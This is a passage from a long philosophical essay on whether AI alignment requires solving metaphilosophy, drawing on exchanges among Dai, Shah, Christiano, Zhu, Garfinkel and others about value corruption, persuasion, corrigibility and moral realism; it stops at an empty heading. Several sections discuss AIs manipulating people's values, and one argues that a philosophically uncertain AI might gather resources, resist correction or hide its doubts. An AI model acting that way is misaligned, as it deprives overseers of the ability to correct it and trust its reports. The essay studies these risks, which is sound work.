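In 2018 Dai described cases of value corruption, a change in someone's values that they would reject if they saw how it came about. He started from a known weakness of machine-learning systems. A program that recognises photographs can be right almost every time and still be completely wrong about an adversarial example, a picture that someone has altered slightly to fool it. Dai saw no reason to expect human values to be free of similar weak points. He had previously thought of human error as like a software bug, which shows up in rare cases. He came to think it more likely that people judge sensibly only within a small region of possible situations, and badly nearly everywhere outside it.

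An AI that meant well could put people in situations their judgment can't handle. It might give them so much power so quickly that their moral development couldn't keep up. It might offer them pleasures that some part of them can't resist, like much stronger versions of today's addictive video games. If it tried to find out what someone most wants by searching for the possibilities that person rates highest, some of the results might rate highly only because they exploit a flaw in the person's judgment. If someone asked for help with moral philosophy, the AI might sincerely produce an argument that was wrong but extremely persuasive.

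Other people's AIs might do such things deliberately, because anyone who can change your values in their own favour has a reason to. Dai thinks attackers would have a large advantage. An AI can learn to manipulate people because success is easy to measure. It could try two messages on a thousand people each, find that one converts 300 and the other 340, and keep the second. A defender would have to teach an AI to block manipulation and let useful information through, and nobody has a comparable way to measure whether the 340 people changed their minds for a good reason. People could protect themselves by cutting off all outside contact, even with friends, who might be repeating what some AI told them, but that would also end most of their moral development. Dai thinks people with simple values would do better, since someone who is sure they are right can have their AI block every message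 that might change their mind.

If people had a theory of what makes a philosophical argument good, an AI could check arguments against it and warn its user about the ones that are merely persuasive. In a later post, Dai writes that defending people against AI-powered persuasion may require solving metaphilosophy.

One reader of the 2018 essay asked how values could be vulnerable at all. A program that misreads a photograph is wrong about what is in the photograph, but a person's values are surely the standard by which anyone would call them wrong. Dai had no definitive answer, but he thought some values are more arbitrary than others. A value someone learned as a child, or one with a deep justification, seems less arbitrary than one caused by a cosmic ray hitting their brain, and a random reaction to an alien situation seems closer to the cosmic ray case. Another reader offered a dilemma.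 Either people can never identify the cases in which their values go wrong, and the problem is hopeless, or they can, and their complete values were never at fault. The dilemma leaves out that this ability can change over time. Someone may be able to see a trap before falling into it, or much later with help, but not while inside it.

Dai's replies show how hard it is to draw the line. He said he wouldn't want to corrupt anyone who shared roughly his own moral outlook. But he might be willing to manipulate people whose values were very likely wrong, such as those who only want to maximise the glory of their god, especially if they were trying to manipulate him. Most people would call that corruption if it happened to them, and to defend it Dai would have to know which values are very likely wrong.

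Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, thought the comparison with machine learning was weaker than it looked, because people can reason slowly and explicitly, notice when they are in a strange situation, and distrust their first reaction. He argued that such reasoning has worked in environments very unlike those humans evolved in. Dai agreed that it often protects people against other people. But he pointed to Nazism, conspiracy theories and cults as cases where it failed, and he doubted that it would protect people against something that searched much harder for weak points.

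### What the persuasion experiments show

In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that conversational AI was more persuasive than even the best-prepared experts they could recruit, who had strong incentives to succeed. According to the newsletter Import AI (2026), the researchers found that training the humans didn't appear to close the gap, and they concluded that the open question is "how, where, and on whose behalf" people will use this ability.

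Someone persuaded by a good argument may be acting on exactly the values they had before, so persuasion isn't the same as corruption. It would be more worrying if AI could persuade people equally well of things that are false, and there is some evidence that it can. In one experiment, people answered quiz and forecasting questions for money while a persuader tried to lead them towards either the right answer or a wrong one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model, was more persuasive than human persuaders in both cases, even though they also had money at stake, and its persuasion changed how much the quiz takers earned. The experimenters could see the harm done by misleading persuasion because the quiz questions had known answers.

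An operator who asked an aligned AI for the arguments about the star systems would also be talking to a very persuasive machine. The question would be much less familiar than a quiz question, and the operator would have no answer key to check afterwards.

### Shah and Dai on corrigible AI

Shah was more hopeful than Dai that corrigible AI would solve this problem. In February 2019, he posted a draft of his newsletter opinion under Dai's argument from philosophical difficulty. He thought the problem was real, but of the possible approaches, he was most optimistic that corrigible AI would "just work", meaning that researchers would solve alignment and enough overseers would care about philosophy to get the answers eventually.

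Dai replied that caring wouldn't be enough if AIs corrupted the overseers' values, by accident or on purpose. He had seen no plausible solution to either problem that didn't involve solving something as hard as metaphilosophy. Shah was very unsure about deliberate corruption, which he saw mainly as a matter of incentives and policy. He was more confident about accidental corruption. He argued that overseers who care about philosophy will think about value drift, because people like him and Dai already do, and that if they tell their AI about it and are risk-averse enough, a corrigible AI will take care not to change their values.

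Dai raised several difficulties with relying on AIs that do what people want. Companies compete for customers, so he expected their AIs to answer to ordinary users, who may not be cautious. The companies could agree to keep some choices away from users, but then someone might leak the technology or reinvent it. If the AIs answered to overseers or their companies instead, those people would have enormous power, and power corrupts. Even people who want to be careful might not know how. Finally, in a fast-moving world a corrigible AI would have to ask its overseer about many things, and it is unclear what it should do if the questions could corrupt the overseer.

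Shah agreed that power was a problem. He hoped that most of it would stay with the overseers and that governments would stop users from seriously harming others. He thought the other difficulties had little to do with AI. People who don't know how to be careful already have that problem, and an AI could help them with it. A corrupting question would presumably corrupt the overseer just as much if the overseer thought of it unaided. The overseer and the AI could work out a theory of value corruption together, and the AI could hold back risky questions until they had finished. Shah wrote that such arguments might show that humanity is doomed, but not that people should work on philosophy now rather than later.

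Dai answered that he was only trying to show that corrigibility might fail, so that people would look harder at the alternatives. He thought two were promising. One was to solve metaphilosophy well enough for an AI to tell good arguments from merely persuasive ones. The other was what he called a hybrid approach, in which the AI also relies on a model of idealised humans, so that it has some way to recover after corrupting the real ones. An AI with either might later undo the damage, perhaps by using superhuman persuasion on the user.

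Shah then asked why the overseer and a corrigible AI couldn't do that work together, since anything people could do now should be easier with such an AI to help. Dai replied that solving metaphilosophy is itself a philosophical problem, so if people have made little progress on it by the time someone builds human-level AI, the AI probably won't help much with it, especially compared with how much it speeds up technology. Dai added that if the AI corrupts anyone's values in the meantime, probably nobody will reverse that.

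Shah considered two reasons why a corrigible AI might be unable to help with metaphilosophy. One is that the subject is too hard, but that would be equally true whether or not people started working on it now. The other is that people didn't start early, which he saw no reason to believe, since they could simply tell the AI that they cared about the subject. He said that whether a corrigible AI can help with hard philosophy was "definitely a crux" for him.

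They then argued about whether AI would make philosophy fall further behind technology than it otherwise would. Shah thought AI might even narrow the gap, because humans are only just capable of philosophy, which may leave more room to improve on them, and because there is a lot of philosophical writing to train on. Dai expected AI companies to spend more on technical ability, because customers will pay for it. He also pointed out that experiments keep technology from going badly wrong even when data is scarce, and that philosophy has nothing similar. Shah replied that AIs would probably end up with roughly the human mixture of abilities, because developers were building them in a way that resembles how humans came about.

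Dai accepted that this might happen. Nobody understands why humans can do philosophy, he said, so nobody can rule out that AIs will acquire the ability for the same unknown reason. But relying on it seemed very risky to him. Even if AIs appeared to help with philosophy, he asked, how would people know that the AIs weren't leading them astray? Shah called the risk of relying on an ability nobody understands "a strong argument for your position". He had already taken his optimism out of the newsletter, and he admitted that he was still optimistic but had no good arguments for it.

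The disagreement is about whether people can get reliable help with philosophy from an AI before they know how to check its philosophy. Under Shah's proposal about risky questions, for example, the overseer would have to decide whether to accept the AI's theory of value corruption, which is itself a piece of philosophy. That would be fine if recognising a correct theory were much easier than finding one, as it is with mathematical proofs. Otherwise, the overseer would already need a correct theory to judge the AI's. The proposal also requires the AI to wait, and an AI company whose competitors don't wait may be unwilling to let it.

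Shah's point about timing is harder to answer. Even if the problem is as difficult as Dai claims, the case for starting now holds only if early work helps or early damage tends to last. The second seems quite plausible to me, because people whose values have changed usually defend the new ones.

### When the question steers the answer

Carlsmith thinks it plausible that people would, on reflection, care a great deal about whether they are being manipulated, and that systematic manipulation of humanity by AIs would therefore be an existential catastrophe. Yet nobody has a good account of what counts as manipulation. Direct brainwashing clearly does, but emotional rhetoric is a less obvious case. Very capable AIs will be able to predict and control people's responses far better than parents can with their children or advertisers with their customers, so an AI trying to avoid manipulation would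 constantly face hard cases.

An AI often couldn't settle moral questions by asking people. The situation might be too complicated for any human to follow, such as an exchange with a million bots through some elaborate data structure, or there might be no time to ask. Or the AI might know that the human would answer A if it explained the situation one way and B if it explained it another way, so its choice of explanation would determine the answer.

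An AI would not need superhuman ability to steer people's moral judgments. Suppose it had to put Schwitzgebel and Cushman's disease case to a hundred philosophers and follow the majority. Going by the study's results, about 32 would choose the gamble if the AI described how many people would be saved, and about 79 would if it described how many would die. Both descriptions are true, and the AI would know the outcome before it asked.

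The AI could toss a coin to choose the wording. Then it wouldn't be steering anybody, but the outcome would depend on chance. It would surely be better to show people both versions and explain the effect. That may be enough in the disease case, because the two descriptions mean the same thing, but it wouldn't be enough for Ruth. Even if the AI tells her that the order of the arguments will determine her view, she won't know which conclusion to keep. The AI would then have to decide how to help her, and whatever it did would influence her again.

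Carlsmith concludes that even fairly minimal safety requires AIs that are able and disposed to extend the concept of manipulation, in ways humans would endorse, to cases humans can't understand. He expects sufficiently advanced AI to have the ability by default, and worries more about the disposition. He doesn't think the AI's concept has to be perfect. Two people with slightly different ideas of honesty can both be honest in all the cases that matter, and an AI that treats honesty as a limit on its behaviour is less likely to run into strange cases than one that tries to be as honest as possible. This is a fair point about honesty, but it may apply less well to manipulation, where by his own account difficult cases would come up all the time.

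Another proposal, which Christiano suggested in reply to Dai, is to make an AI corrigible to an idealised version of people, or to people in some safe environment, instead of to real, corruptible people. The AI could then avoid asking its tired or excitable operator a dangerous question. Dai doubted that even idealised humans would be perfectly safe. Someone would also have to choose the idealisation, which leads to the same circularity Carlsmith found in trying to define ideal reflection. Christiano agreed that deliberating correctly is hard, "and much harder than manipulating values", but thought that he personally could contribute more by working on intent alignment.

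### How many people could safely hold such power?

In his exchange with Shah, Dai cited a similar argument by Alex Zhu, another writer on AI alignment. Zhu claimed in 2018 that you can't separate alignment from what he called metaphilosophical competence, roughly the ability to reach true beliefs reasonably quickly and to see how easily one might do something terrible and permanent by mistake. He imagined a button that makes one person a million billion times more powerful, through some combination of faster thought, greater intelligence and more resources. This is an extreme version of giving someone an AI that does what they want.

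Zhu feared that a person with total power would fall into an "epistemic pit", a badly wrong conclusion that takes an enormous or infinite time to get out of. Humanity as a whole hasn't obviously fallen into a permanent one, and he thought this was because no single ideology has ever clearly dominated the world. Such a person, though, wouldn't have to listen to anyone who disagreed. He guessed, without much confidence, that fewer than a hundred living people, and perhaps none, would have a better than even chance of avoiding an irreversible catastrophe. Someone who realised they lacked the competence could try to do nothing except acquire it, but the threat of a war or pandemic might force them to act before they had finished.

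Christiano asked whether giving the power to the hundredth-best person would be worse than leaving the world as it is. Zhu thought it would probably be better, if about a hundred people passed the test, because he was also pessimistic about the present world. When Christiano asked about the thousandth-best person, Zhu expected the world to get stuck in a bad state. For example, he thought that if any religious leader received this power, the whole world would more likely than not stay religious forever.

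Christiano found this hard to reconcile with any explanation of why the present world avoids such pits. Perhaps it avoids them because many people propose ideas and the best ones win, or because each generation starts with fewer fixed opinions than the last. In either case, a powerful person wouldn't need to be a good philosopher, only to value the existing process and protect it, for instance by letting people who disagree compete, or by raising the next generation safely and then handing over power. Christiano thought that more than 10% of people would endorse some such view and act on it, and that more than 1% would let the world go on deliberating as it does today while preventing things like nuclear war. In 2018, 1% of the world's population was about 76 million people, compared with Zhu's figure of a hundred.

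Christiano's reply shows persuasively that a modest person could be safe with the button without being able to answer the hard questions, as long as they are restrained. But it also depends on the present way of deliberating being good enough to deserve protection. Christiano had pointed out that Zhu's trust in the status quo was itself a strong metaphilosophical claim, and his own trust in it is one too. Another reader defended that trust by saying that ordinary progress has at least worked, slowly and with reversals, while nobody has ever tried empowering one person.

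Even so, the button is easier to handle than the situation Dai fears. A modest person could use total power to stop everyone else from manipulating people, but would lack that power as one of many users with many AIs.

### Would a competent AI accept the arrangement?

Dai has argued that even an AI so good at philosophy that its user can rely on its judgement might not be fully aligned with human intent. A good philosopher should currently be unsure which theory of metaethics is right, and some theories imply that serving people's wishes is sometimes wrong. If moral realism is true and humans want something immoral, the AI should probably follow morality. If a being's real values are the ones it would reach on reflection, the AI's real values might differ from any human's. So an AI with the right amount of uncertainty can't be certain that it ought to do what people want.

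Dai thinks a competent human in this position should keep their options open by gathering generally useful resources and avoiding possible moral catastrophes until someone has solved moral philosophy. A competent AI would apparently have the same reason to do this instead of serving its users. He sees a similar conflict with corrigibility, since the AI would often have to accept correction from people who were wrong about very important matters.

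His practical worry is that training an AI to be certain about serving humans may make it worse at philosophy, because the training penalises reasoning that leads to doubt. The AI might come to believe a strong form of anti-realism, since that fits most easily with obedience. It might say that it is uncertain about metaethics but not apply that uncertainty to its own values. Or it might keep its doubts and hide them.

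The argument assumes that an AI's philosophical beliefs affect what it does, which Dai thinks is true of AI systems now and for the foreseeable future. If they didn't, an AI could resemble Yudkowsky's paperclip machine, which knows what is right but isn't moved by it. Such an AI could be an excellent philosopher and still serve its user. But its users would be relying on an AI that cared only whether people wanted its conclusions, not whether they were good.

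A reader suggested dividing the work. One kind of system would do philosophical research without seeing itself as an agent whose own conduct was in question. Another would use the results to plan on behalf of people and institutions, and others would be simple tools that follow instructions. The reader wasn't sure that this would remove the conflict, though the system with the doubts would at least not be the one taking orders. People would still have to decide which of the research system's conclusions to pass on to the planners. Unless they had some way of recognising good philosophy, they would have to choose the conclusions they found convincing.

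## Whether "correct philosophy" assumes realism about philosophy

To call some philosophy good is to suggest that there is something it can get right. Dai writes about right answers, moral errors and corrupted values, yet many of the people he wants to persuade think that nothing makes a moral answer right except what people care about. If they are correct, it is unclear what a Long Reflection on the star systems could get wrong. The trouble comes from three claims:

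1. No answer to a moral question, and no method of answering one, is correct independently of anyone's attitudes.
2. Reflection on moral questions can go wrong.
3. Reflection can go wrong only if some answer or method is correct independently of anyone's attitudes.

Each claim is plausible, but they can't all be true. If a worldwide debate about the star systems could go wrong, and going wrong requires an independent standard, then some answer or some way of debating is correct whatever anyone thinks, which contradicts claim 1.

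Claim 1 has to mention methods because someone might think that no population ethics is independently correct, but that there is an independently correct way for Ruth to work out what she values. They wouldn't be a moral realist in the usual sense, but they would still be a realist about philosophy, meaning someone who holds that some philosophical answers, or ways of reaching them, are correct or incorrect regardless of anyone's attitudes.

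Many anti-realists think reflection can also go wrong by a person's own standards, so they would deny that going wrong requires an independent standard. Anyone who thinks it does require one must either accept some kind of realism or hold that moral reflection never goes wrong, in which case Dai has nothing to warn about.

### Realists about rationality only

In *Realism and Rationality* (2019), Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, noted a similar tension in the online "rationalist" community to which Dai and Yudkowsky belong. He observed that its members often call themselves anti-realists. Yet they treat it as true that people ought to update their beliefs by the rules of probability, and they argue about which decision theory is correct. Garfinkel compared this to an atheist eagerly following a dispute over which god is the real one.

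Dai replied that few of these people deny every fact about what one should do or think. More often, he said, they are realists about rationality but anti-realists, subjectivists or relativists about morality. This would let them talk about correct philosophical reasoning without believing in moral facts. Garfinkel answered that nearly all the standard arguments against moral facts count equally against facts about rationality. If it is mysterious how there could be a fact that people should help others, and how anyone could detect it, the same is true of a fact that people should believe what the evidence supports.

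Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who joined the discussion, thought "correct" could mean something less mysterious. On his account, people who reason by probabilities will, given unlimited computing power, understand the world better than people who reason in any other way. This is a claim about what works and doesn't imply that anyone should want to understand the world. Garfinkel objected that someone with a short life and a small brain might prefer a more cautious rule that is less likely to leave them badly mistaken, and the facts about unlimited computing wouldn't settle whether they should prefer it.

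Ngo's reading works well for questions whose answers we can eventually check against reality. It is harder to say what it would mean for a method of population ethics to work unless some answers are already better than others.

### Companions in guilt

Philosophers call arguments like Garfinkel's "companions in guilt" arguments. Their usual target is moral error theory, the view that moral claims are all mistaken. Error theorists hold that if cruelty is wrong, a cruel man has a reason to stop even if he enjoys it and his society permits it. Such a reason, which doesn't depend on desires or customs, is called categorical. Error theorists find no categorical reasons in the world that science describes, so they conclude that there are no moral facts.

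Cuneo (2007), in *The normative web*, argues that this proves too much. The philosopher Christopher Cowie, who is a critic of the argument, gives a good example of why in *Good News for Moral Error Theorists* (2015). If a departure board shows that your train leaves at 08:25, you seem to have a reason to believe that it does, whatever you want to believe. That looks like a categorical reason too. In outline, the argument is:

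1. If there are no moral facts, there are no facts about what anyone ought to believe.
2. There are facts about what people ought to believe.
3. So there are moral facts.

Cuneo holds that if the second premise were false, there would be no reason to believe anything, including error theory. No belief would be better justified than any other, and there could be no arguments for anything.

Suppose an anti-realist reader of Dai says that an argument for a critical level is fallacious and that nobody should be persuaded by it. If Cuneo is right, that criticism relies on the kind of fact that the anti-realist rejects in morality. But Cuneo's argument wouldn't tell anyone whether there is a critical level. Cowie (2018) points out in *Companions in Guilt Arguments in Metaethics* that arguments of this kind don't explain what moral facts are or where the case against them fails. A stubborn opponent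 can also accept the parallel and reject facts about what we should believe as well.

Cowie's own reply separates evidence from reasons. The departure board makes it more probable that the train leaves at 08:25, and an error theorist can accept this while denying that anyone is therefore obliged to believe it. Someone who already denies that torture is wrong is unlikely to find this further denial difficult. Cuneo's defenders could insist that a reason to believe something is just evidence for it. But reasons for belief would then be only facts about probability, so they would not be mysterious and would no longer resemble moral reasons.

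This is a strong reply if probability involves no claims about what people ought to think, which is doubtful. Someone has to say how probable a claim must be before it is reasonable to believe it, and which background information counts. Some philosophers define the relevant kind of probability as the confidence a reasonable person would have, which reintroduces the idea of reasonableness.

Jonas Olson also tries to separate the two kinds of reason. In *Moral Error Theory*, Olson (2014) locates the error in irreducible normativity, meaning reasons that cannot be explained in terms of anything else. He thinks reasons for belief can be explained, for instance by the rules of an activity. Chess players ought to protect their king, but only in the sense that the game works that way. In later work he appeals to the function of beliefs, which is to help people find their way around the world.

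*The Perils of Rejecting the Parity Argument* (2023) objects with a story about a Ouija board that gets many ordinary questions wrong at a party and then names some lottery numbers. Someone who buys a ticket, sure of winning, is irrational, even if the board happens to have a magical and perfectly reliable connection to the lottery. So a method isn't reasonable to trust just because it leads to the truth. The paper also notes that if functions can explain what people ought to believe, they might explain morality too, since morality helps people live together. Olson's defense of facts about what people ought to believe would then let some moral facts back in.

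Neither side has won. *No Perils of Rejecting the Parity Argument* (2025) concludes that objections like these will hardly move people who already reject categorical reasons. But even if Cowie and Olson succeed, their argument gives Dai's readers less than they need. The board is evidence because there is a fact about when the train leaves. If there is no fact about whether welfare has a critical level, nothing can be evidence either way, and good reasoning about it can do little more than avoid contradictions. An anti-realist could therefore still talk about correct reasoning on whether simulated minds can feel, but would find it much harder to talk about correct reasoning on whether to create a trillion of them.

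### Standards that approve of themselves

Realists about rationality also have to say what makes their own standards correct. Yudkowsky discussed this in *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom* (2008). People expect the sun to rise tomorrow because it always has. If asked why the future should resemble the past, they may appeal to Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest theory that fits the facts. If asked why they trust this principle, they can say that it has worked before, which again assumes that the future will resemble the past.

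Yudkowsky imagines minds with the opposite standards, which think that something becomes less likely the more often it happens. When asked why they keep using a method that has always failed, they answer that it has never worked before, so it is bound to work now. Their method therefore meets its own standards, as ours does.

Yudkowsky answers that nobody can examine their standards from outside all standards. People have to use the minds they have, including the standards in question, and should look as hard as they can for flaws. He thinks some of the resulting circular reasoning is harmless. So he can trust our expectation that the sun will rise without claiming that any argument could convert the other minds, much as he holds that moral claims can be true even if they don't motivate a paperclip machine.

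The comparison with population ethics is not very comforting. Someone who expects the sun to rise could one day see that it hasn't. But a civilisation of totalists that used totalism to judge its own reflection would probably approve of it, and so would a civilisation that believed in a critical level and judged by that view. Neither would ever meet evidence that its view was wrong.

### If there is no right way to do philosophy

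Leahy's comment on *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* suggests a simpler reply to the objection. He complained that Dai's concept was too broad, but he also thought it plausible that people "are just making up random stuff" out of their prior beliefs and surroundings. On this view there is no right way to do philosophy, just as there are no right preferences. If reflection can fail only by an independent standard, then the Long Reflection can't fail, whatever conclusions people reach.

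Dai, who has spent years on metaphilosophy, called this "definitely a possibility", said he had considered it himself, and wished more people were studying it. This is a considerable concession, because if Leahy is right, nobody will discover the kind of theory of good philosophy that Dai hopes to program into an AI.

Few people could accept the strict version of this view. It implies that neither version of Ruth made a mistake, and that Ruth makes no mistake when, after brainwashing, she wants the universe full of paperclips. Leahy doesn't hold the strict version. He believes that good philosophy makes people stronger, and he compares ways of doing philosophy to procedures for training neural networks. Some are better than others at the tasks people care about, though he assumes that none is best at everything. He therefore has a standard for judging philosophy, but it depends on what people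 care about.

The claim that there is no right way to do philosophy also applies to itself, since it is a philosophical claim. If it is true, nobody can have reached it by correct philosophical reasoning. Garfinkel makes a similar point about anti-realism in general. If there are no facts about what people should believe, it can't be a fact that they should believe anti-realism. He takes the point from Derek Parfit, who allowed that a sceptical argument might succeed even while undermining itself. So the problem doesn't show that Leahy's suggestion is false, but it does make it hard to say what would count as a good reason for accepting it.

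One reader took the suggestion further than Leahy had, arguing that a capable enough AI might find philosophy's right answers for us if it has any, but that people can't leave the matter to AIs if there are none to find. People would need to decide which ways of thinking they endorse before handing decisions to anything smarter than themselves. Leahy thought this was not unreasonable, and said the best way to do it was to improve global coordination and gain more time. The argument still requires that people would lose out in some sense if an AI chose for them, and without an independent standard, that could only be because of their own attitudes.

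### One question at a time

So far "philosophy" has covered very different questions, and it would be odd if realism were true of all of them or of none. It is also easy to confuse whether a question has an answer that doesn't depend on anyone's attitudes with whether anyone could state that answer in a neat theory.

Ngo's phrase "realism about rationality" is mainly about neat theories. According to *Something like realism about rationality*, a wiki page on the debate that followed, he introduced it in September 2018 for a mindset in which reasoning and intelligence are more like momentum than like evolutionary fitness. Physicists can define momentum in one short equation. Fitness is just as real, but nobody can calculate it from a few basic traits, because it depends on the whole animal and its surroundings. Ngo thought this mindset makes it natural to believe in an ideal decision theory,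 or to expect that coherent extrapolated volition would give much the same result however the reflection began.

Ngo was sceptical of all this at the time. A friend told him that accepting a contradiction in one's morality was like accepting as an axiom that 51 is prime (it is 3 times 17). Ngo answered that morality was more like taste in food, and that people might prefer consistent tastes but can ignore that preference if their tastes are strong enough. He now holds something close to the view he was criticising. His earlier position still shows that philosophy could have correct answers without a compact theory of how to find them. If so, that would weaken Dai's hope of solving metaphilosophy, but not his worry about getting things wrong.

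**Consciousness.** Whether a simulated mind can feel pain seems to have an answer that doesn't depend on what anyone thinks, since a mind in pain would still be in pain if everyone agreed that it couldn't feel. Leahy doubts even this, because he isn't sure that "consciousness" refers to anything coherent. One of Garfinkel's readers uses "north" to show how a useful word can fail in this way. A compass points north, but in Greenland the magnetic pole and the pole of the Earth's rotation lie in noticeably different directions, and in deep space there is no north. Similarly, "Can it feel?" might have a clear answer for people and dogs but none for some simulations.

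If the question does have an answer, a large part of Dai's objection holds even if there are no moral facts. Both versions of Ruth value a star system of very happy minds but think it worthless if the minds feel nothing, so both would regard a wrong answer as a disaster. An obedient AI could help people make this mistake without anyone noticing. Whether feeling is what makes a mind matter is a separate, moral question.

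**Decision theory.** In Newcomb's problem, one box holds $1,000, and a second holds either $1 million or nothing. You may take both boxes or only the second. A predictor that is right 99% of the time has already put the million in the second box if and only if it predicted that you would take only that box. People who take one box get $990,000 on average, and people who take both get $11,000. Those who favour taking both reply that the million is already there or not, so taking both always adds $1,000.

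Garfinkel points out that the two sides agree on all these numbers but disagree about what a person should do. He thinks that if anti-realism is true, no decision theory is correct. Dai has cited the popularity of taking both boxes among philosophers as a sign that humans do a lot of bad philosophy, but it is a sign of that only if taking both boxes is a mistake regardless of what those philosophers think.

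If the correct theory is the one whose followers do best, then which theory is correct depends on what we compare. Suppose two players each get 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both betray, while someone who betrays a cooperator gets 5. If both follow a rule of cooperating and we change one player's rule to betraying, that player gains 2 points. If we change both players' rules, each loses 2. Dai makes a similar point about luck. The person who wins most may just be lucky, and if every possible outcome happens in some branch of the universe, the same strategy wins everywhere in some branches and loses everywhere in others. Deciding which branches count for more might itself require a fact about rationality.

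Part of the objection applies here too, because there are facts about what would happen to an AI that followed a given rule. If the rule leads it to give in to every threat, its users will be worse off by their own standards. But these facts are much easier to test, for instance in simulated negotiations, than claims about which theory of choice is correct. Garfinkel gives less than a 10% chance that research on which decision theory is correct will help prevent large accidents with AI.

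In population ethics, the existence of a critical level is the weakest candidate for an independent fact. Logic settles what each theory implies, so an AI could correct people who get the implications wrong. Once Ruth knows all the implications, it is hard to say what further fact she could be missing unless moral realism is true. A moral realist will answer that she is missing the most important fact, and the companions-in-guilt argument is one reason not to dismiss that reply.

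If realism holds only for consciousness, the largest possible losses remain, but the objection becomes narrower. People would need a reliable way to find out which beings can feel, which is a hard problem but more definite than understanding all of philosophy. They could settle the critical level by a vote or a bargain.

### Dai's six possibilities

Dai has never committed himself to moral realism. In *Six Plausible Meta-Ethical Alternatives* (2014), he lists views that he finds plausible and says that he isn't sure which is true. The risk of leaving moral questions for later is different under each:

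1. **There are facts about what everyone should value, and most intelligent beings come to share them.** Civilisations that spread between galaxies tend to discover these facts, though an occasional paperclip maximiser doesn't. Dai labels this realist and internalist. Deferral is safest here, and the main danger is that humanity becomes one of the exceptions, perhaps by building the maximiser.
2. **The facts exist, but only part of each mind responds to them.** Other parts pull elsewhere, and when people finally settle their values they strike a compromise (realist and externalist). A Long Reflection could find the truth about the star systems and people could still do something else.
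3. **There are no such facts, but there is a right way to turn feelings, drives and vague intuitions into consistent preferences** (relativist). Dai told a reader that, in this case, someone could reflect until their views were completely stable and still end up with the wrong values for them. Neither the person nor an AI that helped them would see any sign of trouble.
4. **There is no right way, but each person's reflection leads to one place** (subjectivist). People might stop too early, or someone might change them along the way. Different people may also arrive at different places, so humanity as a whole may have no answer to wait for.
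5. **Reflection doesn't lead to one place** (moral anti-realist). The result might depend on the order of the arguments or on whether someone had coffee first. Waiting would not uncover an answer, and whoever controls the order of the arguments could choose the result. Facts about rationality remain, so a being that already has consistent preferences can still serve them well or badly.
6. **There are no facts about what anyone should do or think, even about what is rational** (normative anti-realist). Perhaps no decision theory does best in every situation, and people have no agreed way to say which wins overall. Deferral can't then lead to an incorrect answer, but no theory of good reasoning exists for an AI to learn either.

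The first three possibilities on the list all include something that is correct independently of our attitudes. Ruth's two reflections are a case of the fifth if nothing more can be said about which order was better. If the third is true, one of the two Ruths may have reflected badly. The two cases would look the same to either Ruth.

Yudkowsky accepted that his own view was around the third or fourth, as Dai used the terms. The difference matters a great deal for coherent extrapolated volition, because on the fourth view an AI would mainly have to predict where a person's own reflection would lead, while on the third it would also have to know the right way to reflect, which nobody can yet state. Dai has since argued that an AI designed around one theory of morality could be disastrous if another is true. For example, designers who assume that people can't be wrong about their values might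 see no point in building AIs that help people think about those values, but if people can be wrong, they may badly need that help.

### Is some credence enough?

Dai's argument may require only that realism might be true. People who take extra care over the question about the star systems may avoid an enormous mistake if there is a correct way to answer it, and they lose only time and effort if there isn't.

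Suppose someone gives a 30% chance that there is a correct answer or method, and a 20% chance that, if there is, careful work now would make the difference between finding it and missing it. If missing it would lose 100 units of value, the work is worth 0.3 × 0.2 × 100 = 6 units, and it is worth doing if it means giving up less than that. If the chance of realism were 0.1%, the work would be worth 0.02 units, and the argument would start to look like Pascal's mugging.

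Giving realism about philosophy a 0.1% chance of being true would be hard to defend. Most philosophers in the 2020 survey accepted or leaned toward moral realism. Realism about philosophy is a weaker claim, because it requires only that at least one philosophical question have an independently correct answer or method, so it is at least as probable as moral realism. Someone who isn't certain of anti-realism can be uncertain about what people really should do, even if, as Garfinkel thinks, a committed anti-realist can't be, since on that view there is nothing to be uncertain about.

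The weaker claim is less useful, however, because a single probability for "philosophy" doesn't show how credences differ between questions. Someone could be nearly sure that there is a fact about which minds can feel, and think there is almost certainly no fact about the critical level. Those credences would support a lot of work on consciousness and little on population ethics.

The argument also counts only the chance that careful work would help, and one of the best-known arguments against moral realism could lower that chance. Garfinkel credits it to the philosopher Sharon Street and finds it very hard to answer. Natural selection favoured moral intuitions that helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, whether or not they were true. If there are moral facts, it would be a remarkable coincidence for our intuitions to match them. In the worst case, there is a correct answer about the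 star systems, but ten thousand years of reflection would bring humanity no closer to it. In the calculation above, the 20% would fall towards zero while the 30% stayed the same.

One reply is that people can do advanced mathematics and quantum physics even though natural selection didn't favour a talent for either. But it is much less clear that a general ability to reason would lead people to moral facts without experiments or proofs to correct their mistakes.

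Some realists go further and say that if realism is false, nothing matters, so people may as well act as if it were true. Most anti-realists would reject this, because their children's lives matter to them whether or not any independent fact makes them matter. They would count years of delay as a real loss. They would also ask how to compare a loss by their own values with a loss by moral facts that they think probably don't exist, since the two have no obvious common scale. The calculation above assumed a common scale without defending it. That assumption does little harm for the question of which minds can feel, because realists and anti-realists would both see a star system full of minds that seem happy but feel nothing as a waste.

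## How reflection could go wrong without an objective standard

In that calculation, careful work had no value in the 70% of cases where no philosophical answer or method is independently correct. Many anti-realists would object that reflection can still go wrong by standards that come from people. They mean at least four things by this, and a hard case helps to tell them apart.

Suppose a colony whose founders have moral views much like ours spends a thousand years reflecting on what to do with its star system. Its members conclude that the best use of the star is to run a billion simulated minds in constant agony, as a monument to their ancestors. They know that the minds feel the agony, they have made no factual error, and they are content with their choice. Nearly everyone today would find this monstrous. Dai's objection survives without realism only if it gives us a reason to guard against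 such an outcome.

### Getting the facts or the logic wrong

The least controversial kind of mistake is a false belief or a bad inference that affects what someone values. The colonists would be making this kind of mistake if they thought that the minds felt nothing, or that the agony kept a trillion other people alive. Fred also makes it, because he thinks he wants to kill Steve to protect people when his motive is hatred, and what his motives are is a matter of fact.

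This account covers many of Dai's worries, including errors about which minds can feel and manipulation through lies. It doesn't cover Carlsmith's example of a novel that turns altruists into egoists without a single false statement, or the case of the colonists, which rules out factual error.

An anti-realist might doubt that the case could happen, because people who defended great cruelties have usually also believed something false, such as that slaves were better off enslaved. Perhaps a thousand years without factual errors would have led the colony somewhere better. But that is a hope about human psychology, and Ruth's two reflections show that people can agree on all the facts and still diverge.

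### Breaking your own standards

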